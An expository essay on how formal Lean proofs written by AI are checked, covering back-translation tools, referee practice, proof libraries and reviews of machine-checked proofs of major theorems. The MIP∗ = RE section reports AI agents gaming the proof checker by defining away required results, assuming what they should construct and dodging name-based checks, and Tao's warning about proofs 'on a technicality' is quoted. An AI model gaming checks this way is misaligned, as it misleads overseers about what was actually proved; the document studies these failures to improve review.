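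Bursuc and colleagues also read specifications by hand in their benchmark, which contained the faulty sorting specification described earlier. They judged about a tenth of the specifications too weak and a further sixth poorly translated, so roughly one in four had a problem in a collection they were preparing to publish.

### Translating a specification back into English

When no test cases exist, someone has to compare the formal text with the English. An AI model can do this, but a model that has just read "sort a list" tends to see sorting in whatever specification follows. Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *claimcheck*, reduce this bias by dividing the work between two models:

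1. The first model sees only the formal specification and describes in plain English what it guarantees.
2. The second model sees the original requirement and that description, but not the formal text, and decides whether they express the same guarantee.

Suppose the requirement is to remove the first element of an array, but the Dafny specification requires the output to equal a[0..a.Length − 1], which is everything except the *last* element. For [7, 8, 9], the output should be [8, 9], but the specification requires [7, 8]. The first model, which isn't given the requirement, describes the specified output in English as all elements except the last. The second model compares that description with the English requirement and finds the mismatch.

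Amster and colleagues tested claimcheck on 3,234 pairs of requirements and formal texts in four languages. They made the faulty pairs by altering correct ones. All 182 faulty Dafny pairs still passed verification. They also included 1,029 rewrites that kept the original meaning, so that a model could not score well just by noticing edits.

Each score below is the mean of the percentage of faithful pairs accepted and the percentage of faulty pairs rejected, so random guessing would score about 50.

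| Method | Lean | Isabelle | Rocq | Dafny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, shown both texts | 79.7 | 81.5 | 79.6 | 84.0 |
| The same, with a list of harmless rewrites and common faults | 83.2 | 85.3 | 83.0 | 88.9 |
| claimcheck, with Sonnet 4.6 as the second model | 87.9 | 91.3 | 88.0 | 93.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, shown both texts | 94.6 | 94.8 | 91.4 | 91.4 |

Hiding the requirement from the first model seems to matter. When that model could see the requirement, the share of faulty pairs that claimcheck rejected fell by 6 to 9 percentage points. But the choice of model matters at least as much. Gemini 3.7 Flash, asked directly, beat claimcheck with Sonnet on three of the four languages. In a variant that used Gemini as the second model and also showed it the formal text, the extra step added at most 4 points.

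Most of claimcheck's advantage came from raising fewer false alarms. On Lean, claimcheck rejected 88% of faulty statements and accepted about 87% of faithful ones. In the earlier example of 1,000 statements, 40 of them faulty, it would flag about 35 of the faulty statements and about 120 of the 960 faithful ones. At the rates measured in Kaufman and Murali's experiment, programmers would find fewer faults and raise about twice as many false alarms. A reviewer using claimcheck would still have to check more than 150 flagged statements, about three-quarters of them faithful.

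Real faults may also be harder to catch than planted ones. In the Isabelle and Rocq tests, more than four-fifths of the faulty statements were the opposite of the original claim, which Amster and colleagues call the easiest defect in their benchmark. They also cite Mathesis, an earlier project that tried the same approach on Lean statements written by AI and labelled by hand. Translating these statements back into English did worse than showing a model both texts, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. That experiment used an older model, but its statements were closer to what reviewers receive.

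Results from the Lean benchmarks are even less encouraging. Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked models to look for six types of error in 92 problems with known answers. The most accurate model caught 87% of the errors, but only 30% of the errors it reported were correct. The model had to name the right type of error, which is harder than saying whether two texts agree.

Running a specification on examples, where possible, gives firmer evidence. Agarwal and colleagues found that an AI judge missed 26% of the faulty specifications that their tests caught. But their method, like Lahiri's test, needs correct and incorrect outputs, which are available from Codeforces but not for a new theorem about infinite groups. Reviewers of mathematics can sometimes test a definition on small cases. Otherwise they have to read it, with or without an AI's help.

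For software, a reviewer can also ask an AI to look for a bad program that satisfies the specification. Amster and colleagues describe a step in the AlphaVerus system that tries to write a trivial program satisfying a given specification. If it succeeds, the reviewer has a concrete bad program to examine. *AfterVibe* (Paltenghi and Chandra, 2026) describes a related test for plain-English specifications, in which an AI agent that has never seen the original program rebuilds it from the specification alone. In one example, a developer's summary had not distinguished failing to read a record from failing to delete it, and the rebuilt program treated the two failures as the same. Both methods produce the kind of bad case that people in the earlier experiments rarely thought of themselves.

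## How journals, proof libraries and formalization projects divide the checking

Tools for finding faulty statements help only if someone is responsible for using them. Mathematics journals ask referees to check papers. Geist, Löwe and Van Kerkhove (2010) write in *Peer review and knowledge by testimony in mathematics* that most referees get a deadline and few other instructions, because editors assume that referees know what to do. Proof libraries and formalization projects have had to be more explicit about how to check, since much of their material now comes from AI agents.

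### What referees check without a certificate

In March 2009 Geist and colleagues sent a questionnaire to 27 editors of mathematics journals, and 13 replied. Of the 11 who answered a question about proofs, six thought a referee should check all of them in detail and five thought a referee should check some, though one of the six admitted to being happy if the referee checked some. On average, the editors estimated that 52% of referees do a good job of checking correctness, with averages of 61% at top journals and 43% at mid-level ones. These are a few editors' impressions, and nobody compared them with the errors that referees actually missed.

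For *Checking correctness in mathematical peer review*, Greiffenhagen (2023) interviewed 95 people, 87 of them journal editors, and collected 100 referee reports on correctness. The interviewees said they spent eight to ten hours on an average paper, though some took 50 hours or more. Most journals ask for only one report on correctness because checking is so slow.

Most referees work out the overall structure of a paper's argument rather than reading it line by line. They then study the steps where they cannot see how the author could succeed, along with anything else that looks suspicious. They may never check the parts that seem routine, and some referee reports say so. Referees rarely find a plain mistake, but they often find a passage they cannot follow, and the author then has to fill the gap.

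Several editors said that referees check a well-known mathematician's work less strictly than a recent PhD's, at least when the mathematician is writing about a familiar subject. Greiffenhagen cites Andersen, who likewise found in seven interviews that referees take reputation into account and look most closely at surprising results. He also cites a survey of 54 mathematicians by Mejia-Ramos and Weber, in which some checked every detail and others trusted certain authors.

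Readers of published papers check even less. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011) interviewed nine mathematicians for *Why and how mathematicians read proofs* and identified three ways of reading a proof: trusting others who have read it, going line by line, and taking it in larger blocks. A 2014 survey of 118 mathematicians, published under the same main title, found that they usually read published proofs for ideas, not to check them. According to *The role of testimony in mathematics* (2020), though, many mathematicians want several experts to have checked a proof before they rely on it in their own work. This makes sense because different experts check in different ways.

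A certificate therefore replaces a check that was already incomplete. It could make published proofs much more reliable, but it may save referees less time than people expect. Greiffenhagen's interviewees spent about as long on a paper as the earlier worked example assumed, but they spent much of that time working out how the argument fits together and what is new in it. Referees still need to do that to judge whether the result is interesting.

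### Theorems that are false as written

Referees also have to deal with theorems whose statements don't quite match what their authors meant. In *AI reviews are the new normal* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), Tim Gehrunger, a mathematician at ETH Zurich, describes a large search for such theorems. He and his colleagues had an AI model, GPT-6.1 Sol, extract the main theorems from papers on the preprint server arXiv and look for explicit counterexamples. They then verified each counterexample and classified it by severity.

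| Worst finding in the paper | January 2025 to July 2026 (656 papers) | August and September 2026 (137 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| No counterexample | 36% | 61% |
| Edge case: the intent is clear but the wording has a gap | 28% | 22% |
| Minor error with a simple repair | 30% | 16% |
| Major error: a central claim needs reworking | 6% | 1.5% |

Gehrunger thinks the most likely reason for the improvement is that authors have begun to run an AI check before they post a paper. He adds that errors in AI-generated arguments may be harder for a model to find. The fall in major errors is based on small numbers, since only two of the 137 papers (1.5%) had one, compared with about eight at the earlier rate. The evidence for the rise in papers with no counterexample is much stronger.

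In almost two-thirds of the earlier papers, a main theorem was false as literally written. No sound kernel would accept a proof of a literal translation, so whoever formalized such a theorem would have to add a condition or change the conclusion. The figures are therefore useful to anyone who has to compare a formal statement with a paper. They do not measure how well referees work, because the papers had not necessarily gone through peer review. They also leave out true theorems with faulty proofs.

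A reviewer therefore has to know the subject to judge whether a difference between the paper's theorem and the Lean version matters. If the paper's theorem fails only when n = 0 and the Lean version assumes n > 0, the change is a harmless repair. If the Lean version assumes n > 100 because the AI could not prove the smaller cases, it is a weaker theorem. Both changes add one hypothesis, so comparing the wording alone is not enough to tell them apart.

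### Rules for authors and referees

In June 2026, a working group of 16 scholars, most of them mathematicians or computer scientists, published the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics*. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, and more than 2,600 people have signed it. The working group warns that formalizations can be plausible but wrong, and says the difficulty lies in translating between a computer's version of a concept and a person's.

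Most of the relevant recommendations are for authors, who should disclose the tools they used, supply formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate" to make reviewing easier, and accept sole responsibility for correctness. The group also suggests that mathematical organizations might require people to describe the central arguments that automated tools produce, or require formal verification or an outside review before submission. Reviewers should follow the publisher's rules, disclose any use of AI and take responsibility for their recommendations.

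The declaration does not include a recommendation that referees who receive a formal proof compare its statement with the one in the paper, so a journal could follow every recommendation without ensuring that anyone makes the comparison. The suggestion about describing central arguments might help indirectly, because an author who has to explain a proof to people has to understand the objects in it.

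Making authors responsible fits custom. Greiffenhagen's interviewees agreed that the author is primarily responsible for correctness, and one put the author's share at 100% and the referee's at 85%. But the custom assumes that authors know their own papers best. An author who asks an AI to write the Lean code may be unable to read the formal statement, and then neither the author nor an ordinary referee can easily check it.

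### Libraries and registries

The maintainers of proof libraries have to decide how much AI-written code they will read. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) counts about 15 new arXiv papers a month on formalization in early 2024 and about 160 in September 2026. Over the same period, new public code repositories that mention Lean 4 or Mathlib rose from about 60 a month to almost 3,000, partly because coding agents create them.

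A proof library can cope with AI-generated code by refusing it. Commelin (2026), a Mathlib maintainer, told a contributor that such code is too easy to produce and that it was not clear why people should spend time reviewing it. Commelin also saw no point in risking Mathlib's quality by adopting large amounts of AI code that nobody had tested in use, but stressed that this was a personal opinion. If other maintainers agree, Mathlib's definitions will stay trustworthy, but AI systems will write new definitions far faster than Mathlib's reviewers vet them.

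Other collections accept a wider range of work than Mathlib and check it less thoroughly. Lean Pool, for example, takes formalizations outside Mathlib's scope and replaces Mathlib's "high-bar human review" with linters (programs that look for known bad patterns) and a language model's judgement. So when an author reports that a Lean library has accepted a result, the reader still needs to know which library it was and whether a person read the definitions.

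A registry can leave the code where it is and record only who or what has checked it. A developer known as GasStationManager started one for AI-assisted Lean proofs in February 2026. Software checks the proofs automatically, and human experts can sign off on whether the Lean statements match the claims in the literature (GasStationManager, 2026, *VibeRegistry / slopnet*). A later post, *Updates* (GasStationManager, 2026), recommends that every such project keep its theorem statements in a separate folder for tools like comparator to check against, because many researchers who now formalize their work are new to Lean.

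*Palomar*, a post on the blog What's new that announces another registry of Lean-verified mathematics, lists much the same checks as the Xena Project's four questions. Software cannot settle one of these checks, the comparison of meanings. VibeRegistry invites an expert to sign for that check, but an expert has to volunteer.

Some releases now state how far the checking has gone. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the Italian company noze, examines OpenAI's August release. A file in that release lists the 12 main results, where each formal statement is and which axioms it uses, so a reader can find the 12 statements without searching 249 pages. It also gives the review status as "agent-reviewed", which is close to the kind of label Kallel and El Louadi propose.

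### Reviewing statements before anyone proves them

A referee usually sees a formal statement after somebody has proved it. In large projects, people can review the statement before it is proved, as the team that formalized the Poincaré conjecture did for about 90 intermediate results. The conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s, says that every closed three-dimensional space in which any loop can shrink to a point is topologically a three-dimensional sphere. The formal proof came to about 3.2 million lines of Lean, later cut to 2.8 million. *An AI-Assisted Formalization of the Poincaré Conjecture* (Zhang, Delaval and colleagues, 2026) describes how the team divided the work.

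Three engineers ran the AI agents, and mathematicians reviewed what the agents had to prove. Each intermediate result, or milestone, had a Lean statement with its definitions, a reference to the mathematical source, any known corrections to that source, and a note on how general the result needed to be. The review had two passes:

1. Reviewers compared the written definitions and statement with the source and with the later steps that would use them.
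2. Reviewers then inspected the full statement that Lean had built from the written one, looking for parameters or assumptions that nobody had intended.

The second pass is necessary because Lean fills in details the author leaves out. For example, if a file declares near the top that the space M is compact, Lean can attach that assumption to every later theorem about M in the same part of the file. A reviewer who reads only the text of the theorem will not see the assumption.

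The agents could not change an agreed statement. If they ran into a problem with one, the mathematicians reviewed it, and the coordinator recorded the correction and reopened any reviews that depended on it. The team found some inconsistent statements this way, which showed reviewers what they had missed. The experiments described earlier suggest that this kind of feedback is valuable.

The final certificate does not depend on the 90 milestone reviews. The team stated the final theorem using only Mathlib's definitions and confirmed with comparator that the proof establishes exactly that statement, so a reader who trusts Mathlib does not have to trust any of the milestones. A wrong milestone could not have made the kernel accept a false final theorem, but it could have wasted days of work, and the reviews mainly served to prevent that. They will matter more to outsiders if other projects reuse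 the intermediate results.

An AI agent can also do this early review. In Zhang, Sun and colleagues' *LeanMarathon* (2026), one agent compares the target theorem, its written description and the Lean statement before other agents start on the proof. It cannot edit anything and does not see the source proof. If it reports a mismatch, a different agent fixes it and the review starts again. The system formalized all seven target theorems from two research papers. As with the Poincaré milestones, early review saves effort because lemmas proved for the wrong target are wasted.

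### Shortcuts in the MIP∗ = RE project

*Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP∗ = RE* describes how a team learned what to check by watching its AI agents make mistakes. The agents wrote all 126,367 lines of the Lean library. The theorem concerns a test in which a referee questions two provers who share quantum entanglement but cannot communicate.

One step in the published proof defines an operator as a sum over the edges of a graph and shows that it equals M⁻¹I − K. An agent instead defined the operator as M⁻¹I − K. The equation then held by definition, so Lean accepted a one-line proof that skipped the work of deriving it from the sum. Another lemma was supposed to construct a certain measurement, but the agent's version assumed that the measurement already existed. A third was supposed to produce projectors close to a given measurement, but the agent's version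 allowed a trivial projector on an unrelated one-dimensional space, which was no use to the next step of the proof.

The number of gaps that Lean flagged was a misleading measure of progress. On 29 April, only the main theorem still contained the placeholder "sorry", but 114 of the 283 results that the team was tracking were unfinished because their statements, proofs or dependencies were not settled. When the team restored the proper statements in May, the number of placeholders rose from one to ten, even though the project was in better shape.

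The team then turned the failures into automatic checks. One program looks for names that agents tend to give to unproved assumptions, and another looks for hypotheses that repeat a theorem's conclusion. At first these programs only reported what they found, but later they blocked any change that failed. The first program came into use on 11 May. When run on old versions of the code, it flags 63 results on 6 May and none from 11 May until 5 June. Most of that drop is probably due to real repairs, since the team was restoring statements at the time. But an agent can pass a check on names by choosing another name, so the team also continued to review the mathematics.

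The project's records contain 21,651 review comments and reports. Of these, 55% concern the mathematics and its agreement with the paper, 32% concern explanation and the design of the library, and 12% concern the build and review systems. These figures cannot establish that people shifted their attention, because they combine comments by people with comments by AI agents, and there is no similar project without a certificate to compare them with.

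The human review at the end is better evidence of what people did. A co-author of the original theorem compared the final formal statements with the published ones, then joined the rest of the team in reading the definitions behind the formal statements, down to Lean's basic concepts. The co-author also had to judge differences between the formal and published proofs, of which the project had recorded 25. Some were errors in the published version, which had omitted two conditions from the theorem. Few projects can call on a co-author of the theorem as a reviewer.

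### Limiting what people have to read

A project can also be designed so that reviewers have less to read. Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Lean-QuantumAlg*, built a framework for quantum algorithms. They were worried about valid proofs that don't establish what the AI claims. Suppose an AI claims that a circuit swaps two quantum bits using three basic gates. It could prove that the circuit performs the swap and separately prove that 3 = 1 + 1 + 1. Both proofs would be valid, but the second wouldn't show that the circuit uses three gates.

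In the framework, a single formal statement covers both an algorithm's correctness and the number of steps it takes, for the same run of the same circuit. A person reads the problem the algorithm must solve and the list of operations it may use, including which of them count as a single step. Lean checks everything else. For Grover's search algorithm, a reviewer who already trusts the framework has to read about 80 of the 37,742 lines of code (0.21%), while one who doesn't trust it yet has to read about 3,200.

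The saving is therefore large only after somebody has audited the shared definitions properly, and the percentages count lines, not reading time.

### A dashboard that few people have used

*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) openly describes a missing human check. The paper presents a Lean library for research on the border between economics and computer science, meant to let researchers formalize their papers without learning Lean. By July 2026, the library contained 20 fully formalized papers and 4 partly formalized ones, with 986,391 lines of code.

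Each paper has one short file of only its definitions and theorem statements. A dashboard shows every statement as it appears in the paper, the Lean version, an AI's translation of the Lean back into ordinary mathematics, and an AI verdict, which the system produces in two steps much as claimcheck does. A human reviewer can then record whether the Lean statement is right. The system stores who made each judgement and when, along with a digital fingerprint of the statement, so anyone can tell if the statement has changed since.

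Garg writes that people have used the dashboard only "sparsely". The 20 papers count as fully formalized because the Lean code compiles and the AI review concluded that the statements are faithful. Garg calls the human comparison the key bottleneck and the part of the project that lags most. He also reports that errors in translating statements are the most common problem the project has found.

Unfamiliarity with the papers cannot be the main reason, because Garg wrote or co-wrote 14 of the 20. Reading Lean is a more serious obstacle. The library defines Thompson sampling, a standard method for choosing among uncertain options, and Garg admits he cannot readily tell whether the Lean version is right. Shared definitions add to the work. For example, one theorem states that a function is convex, using the library's own definition of "convex". A reviewer could approve the theorem on the dashboard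 without opening that definition, and the project does not ask people to validate its shared definitions.

The project's rules probably also help explain why the AI review was done but the human review mostly was not. Its software requires a paper to pass AI review before anyone can declare it formalized, but human review is optional. The AI review is not fully independent, because the judges are the same kind of agents as those that wrote the Lean code and may make the same mistakes.

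Although Lean saved time on proofs and the project had a tool for reviewing statements, the human review of those statements remained mostly undone as the library grew to 20 papers. Garg is open about this and does not assume that a passing check settles everything. He expects most future users to rely on the AI review in the same way. He thinks it may not be enough when the stakes are high, and is unsure whether it is enough for conference submissions.

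In a separate project, also named EconCSLib, an expert in Lean instead writes the main definitions and statements, and the AI helps with the proofs. Garg describes the two projects as opposite ends of a trade-off between speed and human care. He hopes to eventually use the other library's definitions in his own.

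## Machine-checked proofs of major theorems: who checked what

Few people have used Garg's dashboard to compare formal statements with papers, but famous theorems attract more volunteers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, and dozens of people had compiled it by the next day.

### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the function's zeros, other than those at −2, −4, −6 and so on, have real part ½. Alpöge produced a claimed proof with Anthropic's AI model Claude and released it as 17 million lines of Lean code, without a paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages.

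Nobody has read all the code in the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis. Cutts (2026), in *AI is turning math into a science*, estimates that one person would need more than 13 working years to read it at the speed of ordinary prose. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, instead spent the day of the release running checks with the AI coding agent Claude Code. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) lists how far each check had got by 22:05 UTC.

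| Check | Problem it would reveal | Result by 22:05 UTC |
|---|---|---|
| Compile all 175,187 files | Broken code | Passed at 16:43 |
| List the axioms behind the five main theorems | Gaps or extra assumptions | Only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Compare the Mathlib files with the official copies | An altered library | Identical |
| Replay every file through Lean's kernel | Code that got around the kernel | Passed at about 18:17 |
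| Run the independent kernel nanoda | A bug in Lean's own kernel | Accepted at 19:05, after 28 minutes |
| Run the independent kernel con-leche | The same | Accepted at 21:19, after 3 minutes |
| Compare statements with con-leche | A proof of some other statement | All five matched |
| Run comparator from start to finish | The same | Statements and axioms passed, kernels still running |

The version of con-leche that came with the newest Lean release neither accepted nor rejected the proof, because it did not support a kind of definition the proof uses. A newer version accepted the proof. A report that "several kernels" accepted a proof should therefore list the versions.

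On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the statement and proof of the Riemann hypothesis were correct. By then comparator had confirmed that the statement matched Mathlib's, and the proof had been accepted by Lean's official kernel and several checkers written by outside programmers.

Both comparison tools can work on exports, which are plain data files, so reading them can't run any code hidden in the Lean source. The tools compare the export of the submitted proof, which took up about 62 gigabytes, with a second export that holds only the statements.

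People still have to judge whether the statement in the second file is the Riemann hypothesis. In Mathlib's version, if ζ(s) = 0 and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then s has real part ½. Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* describes how the condition s ≠ 1 was added. David Loeffler, who built Mathlib's zeta function with Michael Stoll, first announced a formal statement without it. The mathematicians Jordan Ellenberg and Kevin Buzzard then pointed out a possible problem at s = 1.

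The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean functions need a value everywhere, and Mathlib's construction happens to give about −0.977 there. If it had given 0, s = 1 would have counted as a zero with real part 1, and the formal statement would have been false without a condition excluding that point. The condition turned out to make no difference, but expert readers had noticed the risk and removed it before anyone had a proof.

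The release also includes proofs of three theorems about Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe primes in sequences such as 1, 5, 9, 13. These theorems rely on nine lines of the release's own definitions. A comparison tool can confirm that the code proves the theorems as defined there, but somebody has to read the definitions to check that they are right, and the communities' certification does not mention them.

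Artificial Wasteland, the website written by AI agents, examined these definitions by removing conditions and looking for counterexamples. Two of the definitions cover only zeros with real part strictly greater than 0, which might look like a way to avoid awkward cases. The condition does exclude genuine zeros, and it should. For example, one of the simplest L-functions is

(1 − 2⁻ˢ) · ζ(s).

The first factor is zero at s = 2πi/log 2 ≈ 9.06i, which has real part 0, and at every whole-number multiple of that value. Mathematicians have long known about such zeros, and the generalized hypothesis does not cover them. If the definitions had said "at least 0", the theorems would have been false and therefore unprovable.

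On 25 November Luke Sernau, also at Anthropic, released a rewritten proof whose compact edition has about 76,000 lines. At Cutts's reading speed, one person could read it in about 16 working days if the lines are of ordinary length. The new proof uses the same definitions file but a different version of Mathlib. Sutherland built and checked it, but said he had not formally checked that the two versions of the statements are equivalent.

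Mathematicians have only begun to study the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Plus Maths) reports that hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Thorne, a number theorist, talk about the proof. The Lean community had declared full confidence in the result ten days earlier, so they probably came more to understand the proof than to verify it. Cutts recalls that Ellenberg had said a year before that he would not count a huge Lean proof of the hypothesis as a proof, because it would not produce understanding.

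A smaller result from August 2026 shows that people may keep working on an argument after a machine has checked it. Claude proved that more than 67.25% of the zeta function's nontrivial zeros have real part ½. Alpöge and a colleague examined the argument while Claude and another employee wrote a Lean version, which passed comparator, according to Anthropic. Three weeks after the announcement, a speaker at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in Bonn offered a shorter, simpler proof.

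On the day Alpöge released his proof, another proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared without a certificate, in a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) points out that claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong. The mathematician Brian Conrad had been reading Masullo's draft for months. Torres reports that about eight hours after it went online, several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models.

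Readers looked for faulty steps in Masullo's draft, but for Alpöge's proof of the same theorem they ran kernels and compared statements. Alpöge had published no readable argument, so his readers had little choice, though the difference does resemble a shift in what readers check.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Axiom's formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups is harder to review because the theorem's statement is much longer. The theorem lists the groups that all finite groups are built from. According to nLab's *classification of finite simple groups*, there are 18 infinite families and 26 individual "sporadic" groups, and the original proof filled 500 journal articles.

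Mathlib does not yet define most of the sporadic groups, so Axiom's statement relies on Tau Ceti, an AI-generated Lean library. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from over 900 Tau Ceti files, according to the Xena Project. As of 12 November, Buzzard knew of nobody who had carefully checked Tau Ceti's definitions of the sporadic groups.

| Formal statement | What a reader has to check beyond Mathlib |
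|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | Nothing |
| Fermat's Last Theorem | Nothing |
| Riemann hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions | 9 lines of definitions |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry | Over 10,000 lines |

The Hodge entry is a proposed statement without a proof, so it lacks even the indirect check on definitions that a proof provides.

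Errors in the definitions of the sporadic groups may be less dangerous than they sound. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG* (van Doorn, 2019) gives an earlier Lean statement of the classification, with human-written definitions. It describes most of the sporadic groups by a presentation, which is a list of generators and the equations they satisfy. A presentation determines exactly one group. If a typing error made it describe the wrong group, the real one would be missing from the classification's list, and the theorem would have no proof.

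The kernel can't catch definitions that are too loose, and this risk is greater in the infinite families. For example, a definition of "group of Lie type", which covers most of the families, might admit every finite simple group and so make the theorem trivial. If each of Tau Ceti's sporadic definitions also determines a single group, reviewers with limited time should start with the families. They could also update van Doorn's statement to current Lean and try to prove it equivalent to Axiom's.

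### Fermat's Last Theorem

The final statement of Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem has none of these problems, because Mathlib already contains that statement. Anthropic reports that the 13-million-line proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and that a comparator confirmed its final statement matches Mathlib's. The independent checker nanoda also accepted the proof.

Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that company staff wrote only one line of Lean, the statement of the goal, and occasionally commented on priorities. Between 7 and 17 August 2026, Claude agents wrote and proved 29,511 theorems on the way to the result. Before working on a statement, other agents usually checked that it was true as written, and they caught several false ones. On the seventh day, an agent noticed that a statement's assumptions might be impossible to satisfy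 for many values of one variable, which would make the statement vacuously true for those values. Few of the human participants in the earlier experiments raised that kind of question.

People checked some of the work after the agents finished. Buzzard, who holds a five-year grant to formalize the same theorem, compiled the code himself. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from the result. That is fair, because mathematicians have accepted Andrew Wiles's proof since the 1990s. In 1993, about two months into the checking of Wiles's first version, a reviewer's question exposed a serious gap that took him a year to repair. A kernel would have rejected any formal version that still contained the gap.

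Anthropic does not report that people checked the 29,511 intermediate statements. The final theorem does not depend on such a check, for the same reason that the Poincaré conjecture did not depend on its milestone reviews. But Buzzard told Anthropic that AI-written formal proofs are now robust enough to build on, and anyone who builds on this one will need to know what its theorems cover. It proves well-known theorems by Mazur and Ribet only in the special cases that the argument needs, so someone who sees "Mazur's theorem" marked as proved could easily assume that the proof covers the full theorem.

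### OpenAI's 722 papers

A more basic problem with the papers OpenAI released in October 2026 is that readers may not know which theorem Lean checked. About 45% of the papers came with some Lean code, but for around 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code has no formal version of the paper's main result.

Lech's conjecture concerns multiplicity, a whole number that measures how complicated a ring is near a point. The conjecture is that this number can't go down when a local ring is enlarged by a "flat" extension, which preserves much of the ring's structure. OpenAI's paper announces a proof without restrictions on dimension or characteristic, but its Lean code only goes as far as Corollary 5.4, which Buzzard calls "already an impressive achievement". Anyone who wants to rely on the full conjecture still has to check the written argument as a referee would.

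OpenAI has retracted three of the papers because of a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code. This is weak evidence that Lean code makes retraction less likely. Since 55% of the papers have no Lean code, there would be about a one-in-six chance that all three retracted papers lacked it even if retractions were unrelated to Lean. The same error may also have affected all three papers, in which case they amount to a single piece of evidence.

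McBurnett downloaded all the Lean proofs from the release and ran checks on them, though he admitted that he did not understand any of them. Outsiders therefore no longer have to take OpenAI's word that the code passes. But his checks can't show whether the formal statements match the claims in the papers. Nobody had systematically tested that by mid-November, though Buzzard had no reason to expect mismatches.

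A valid formal proof of a correct statement may still leave the paper's written argument unchecked. Torres describes a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen examined OpenAI's earlier result that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof does not correspond to its written one. The theorem is still true if the formal statement is right, but a mathematician who uses a step from the written proof may be relying on something that Lean never checked.

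### Reviews of ten earlier results

The ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026 have had more human review. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used it to prepare the manuscripts, and it then formalized each argument. In *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) examined 18 reports on these results. No confirmed error in a main result remains in those reports.

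Software that extracted text from the PDF caused one reported error. In the chapter on quantum parallel repetition, a condition requires the average probability of *failure* to exceed a threshold. The manuscript writes failure as W with a bar over it. The software dropped the bar, so the condition appeared to be about success, and a reviewer objected that the inequality was reversed. The objection was reasonable for the altered formula, which has a counterexample. The reviewers withdrew the objection after they looked at the typeset page.

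The kernel had already accepted a proof of the chapter's main formal theorem, so if the formal statement was right, the objection could only have affected the written argument. Reviewers who find an apparent error in a formally proved result should therefore first check that they are reading the right formula, then compare the written proof with the Lean version.

One of the two reviewers of the chapter on Ehrhart's conjecture, which concerns the volume of certain convex bodies, asked for minor revisions. The other asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to verify independently. Sienicki and Sienicki call this the most substantial reservation in the record and describe verification as incomplete. That description is fair to the manuscript but understates what the machine-checked proof establishes. If the formal statement expresses the conjecture, the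 kernel has verified that the inequality holds, and the remaining question is whether people can follow the written proof.

The reports suggest that many reviewers worked much as referees do when a proof has no certificate. Some compared the manuscript with the formal statement, but others worked through constants and lemmas or commented on the exposition. Sienicki and Sienicki do not say how much time anyone spent on each task, so we can't tell from the record whether certificates changed the reviewers' priorities.

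The group of reviewers may also be small. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that the 18 reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers, and three of the ten chapters have only one report. They organized the review project, contributed to it and worked on the chapter with the missing bar, so they are not independent of the record they assess. Some contributors chose to remain unnamed. Generative AI also helped to write and check the audit.

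Later research gives some independent support. Zhou separately constructed a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, the subject of the disputed 223-line statement described earlier. So the conjecture is false even if OpenAI's counterexample has a flaw, although Zhou's paper does not reproduce OpenAI's stronger claim of infinitely many such groups. Song proved that the closest vector problem is hard to approximate even within a factor of about n^(1/8), where OpenAI had proved it for n^(1/400). Song's result implies OpenAI's if both use the same definitions and assumptions.

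Building on a theorem tests its statement as well as its proof, because people have to work with its definitions. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis described this process in 1979. But Zhou had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, so the support from Zhou's work is not fully independent of OpenAI's systems.

### Technicalities and kernel bugs

Tao warned in February 2026 that a Lean certificate can be worthless if an AI produces it without supervision from a Lean expert. The proof may add axioms beyond the standard three or rely on malicious code. Or the formal statement may contain a subtle error that lets the AI prove it "on a technicality", which Tao considered a particular risk when an AI also writes the statement.

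He was responding to a public challenge to AI systems to solve ten research problems, but he drew on experience from the website that collects Erdős's problems. The site had been receiving AI-generated proofs for several months and had published guidance on checking them. In one documented example of a proof on a technicality, an AI solved Problem 124 in a weaker form than Erdős had intended.

The proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and Fermat's Last Theorem avoid both of Tao's problems, since they use only the standard axioms and prove statements that experts had already vetted. Axiom's classification is more exposed to them because its definitions come from an AI-generated library. So is any OpenAI paper whose Lean code introduces its own definitions.

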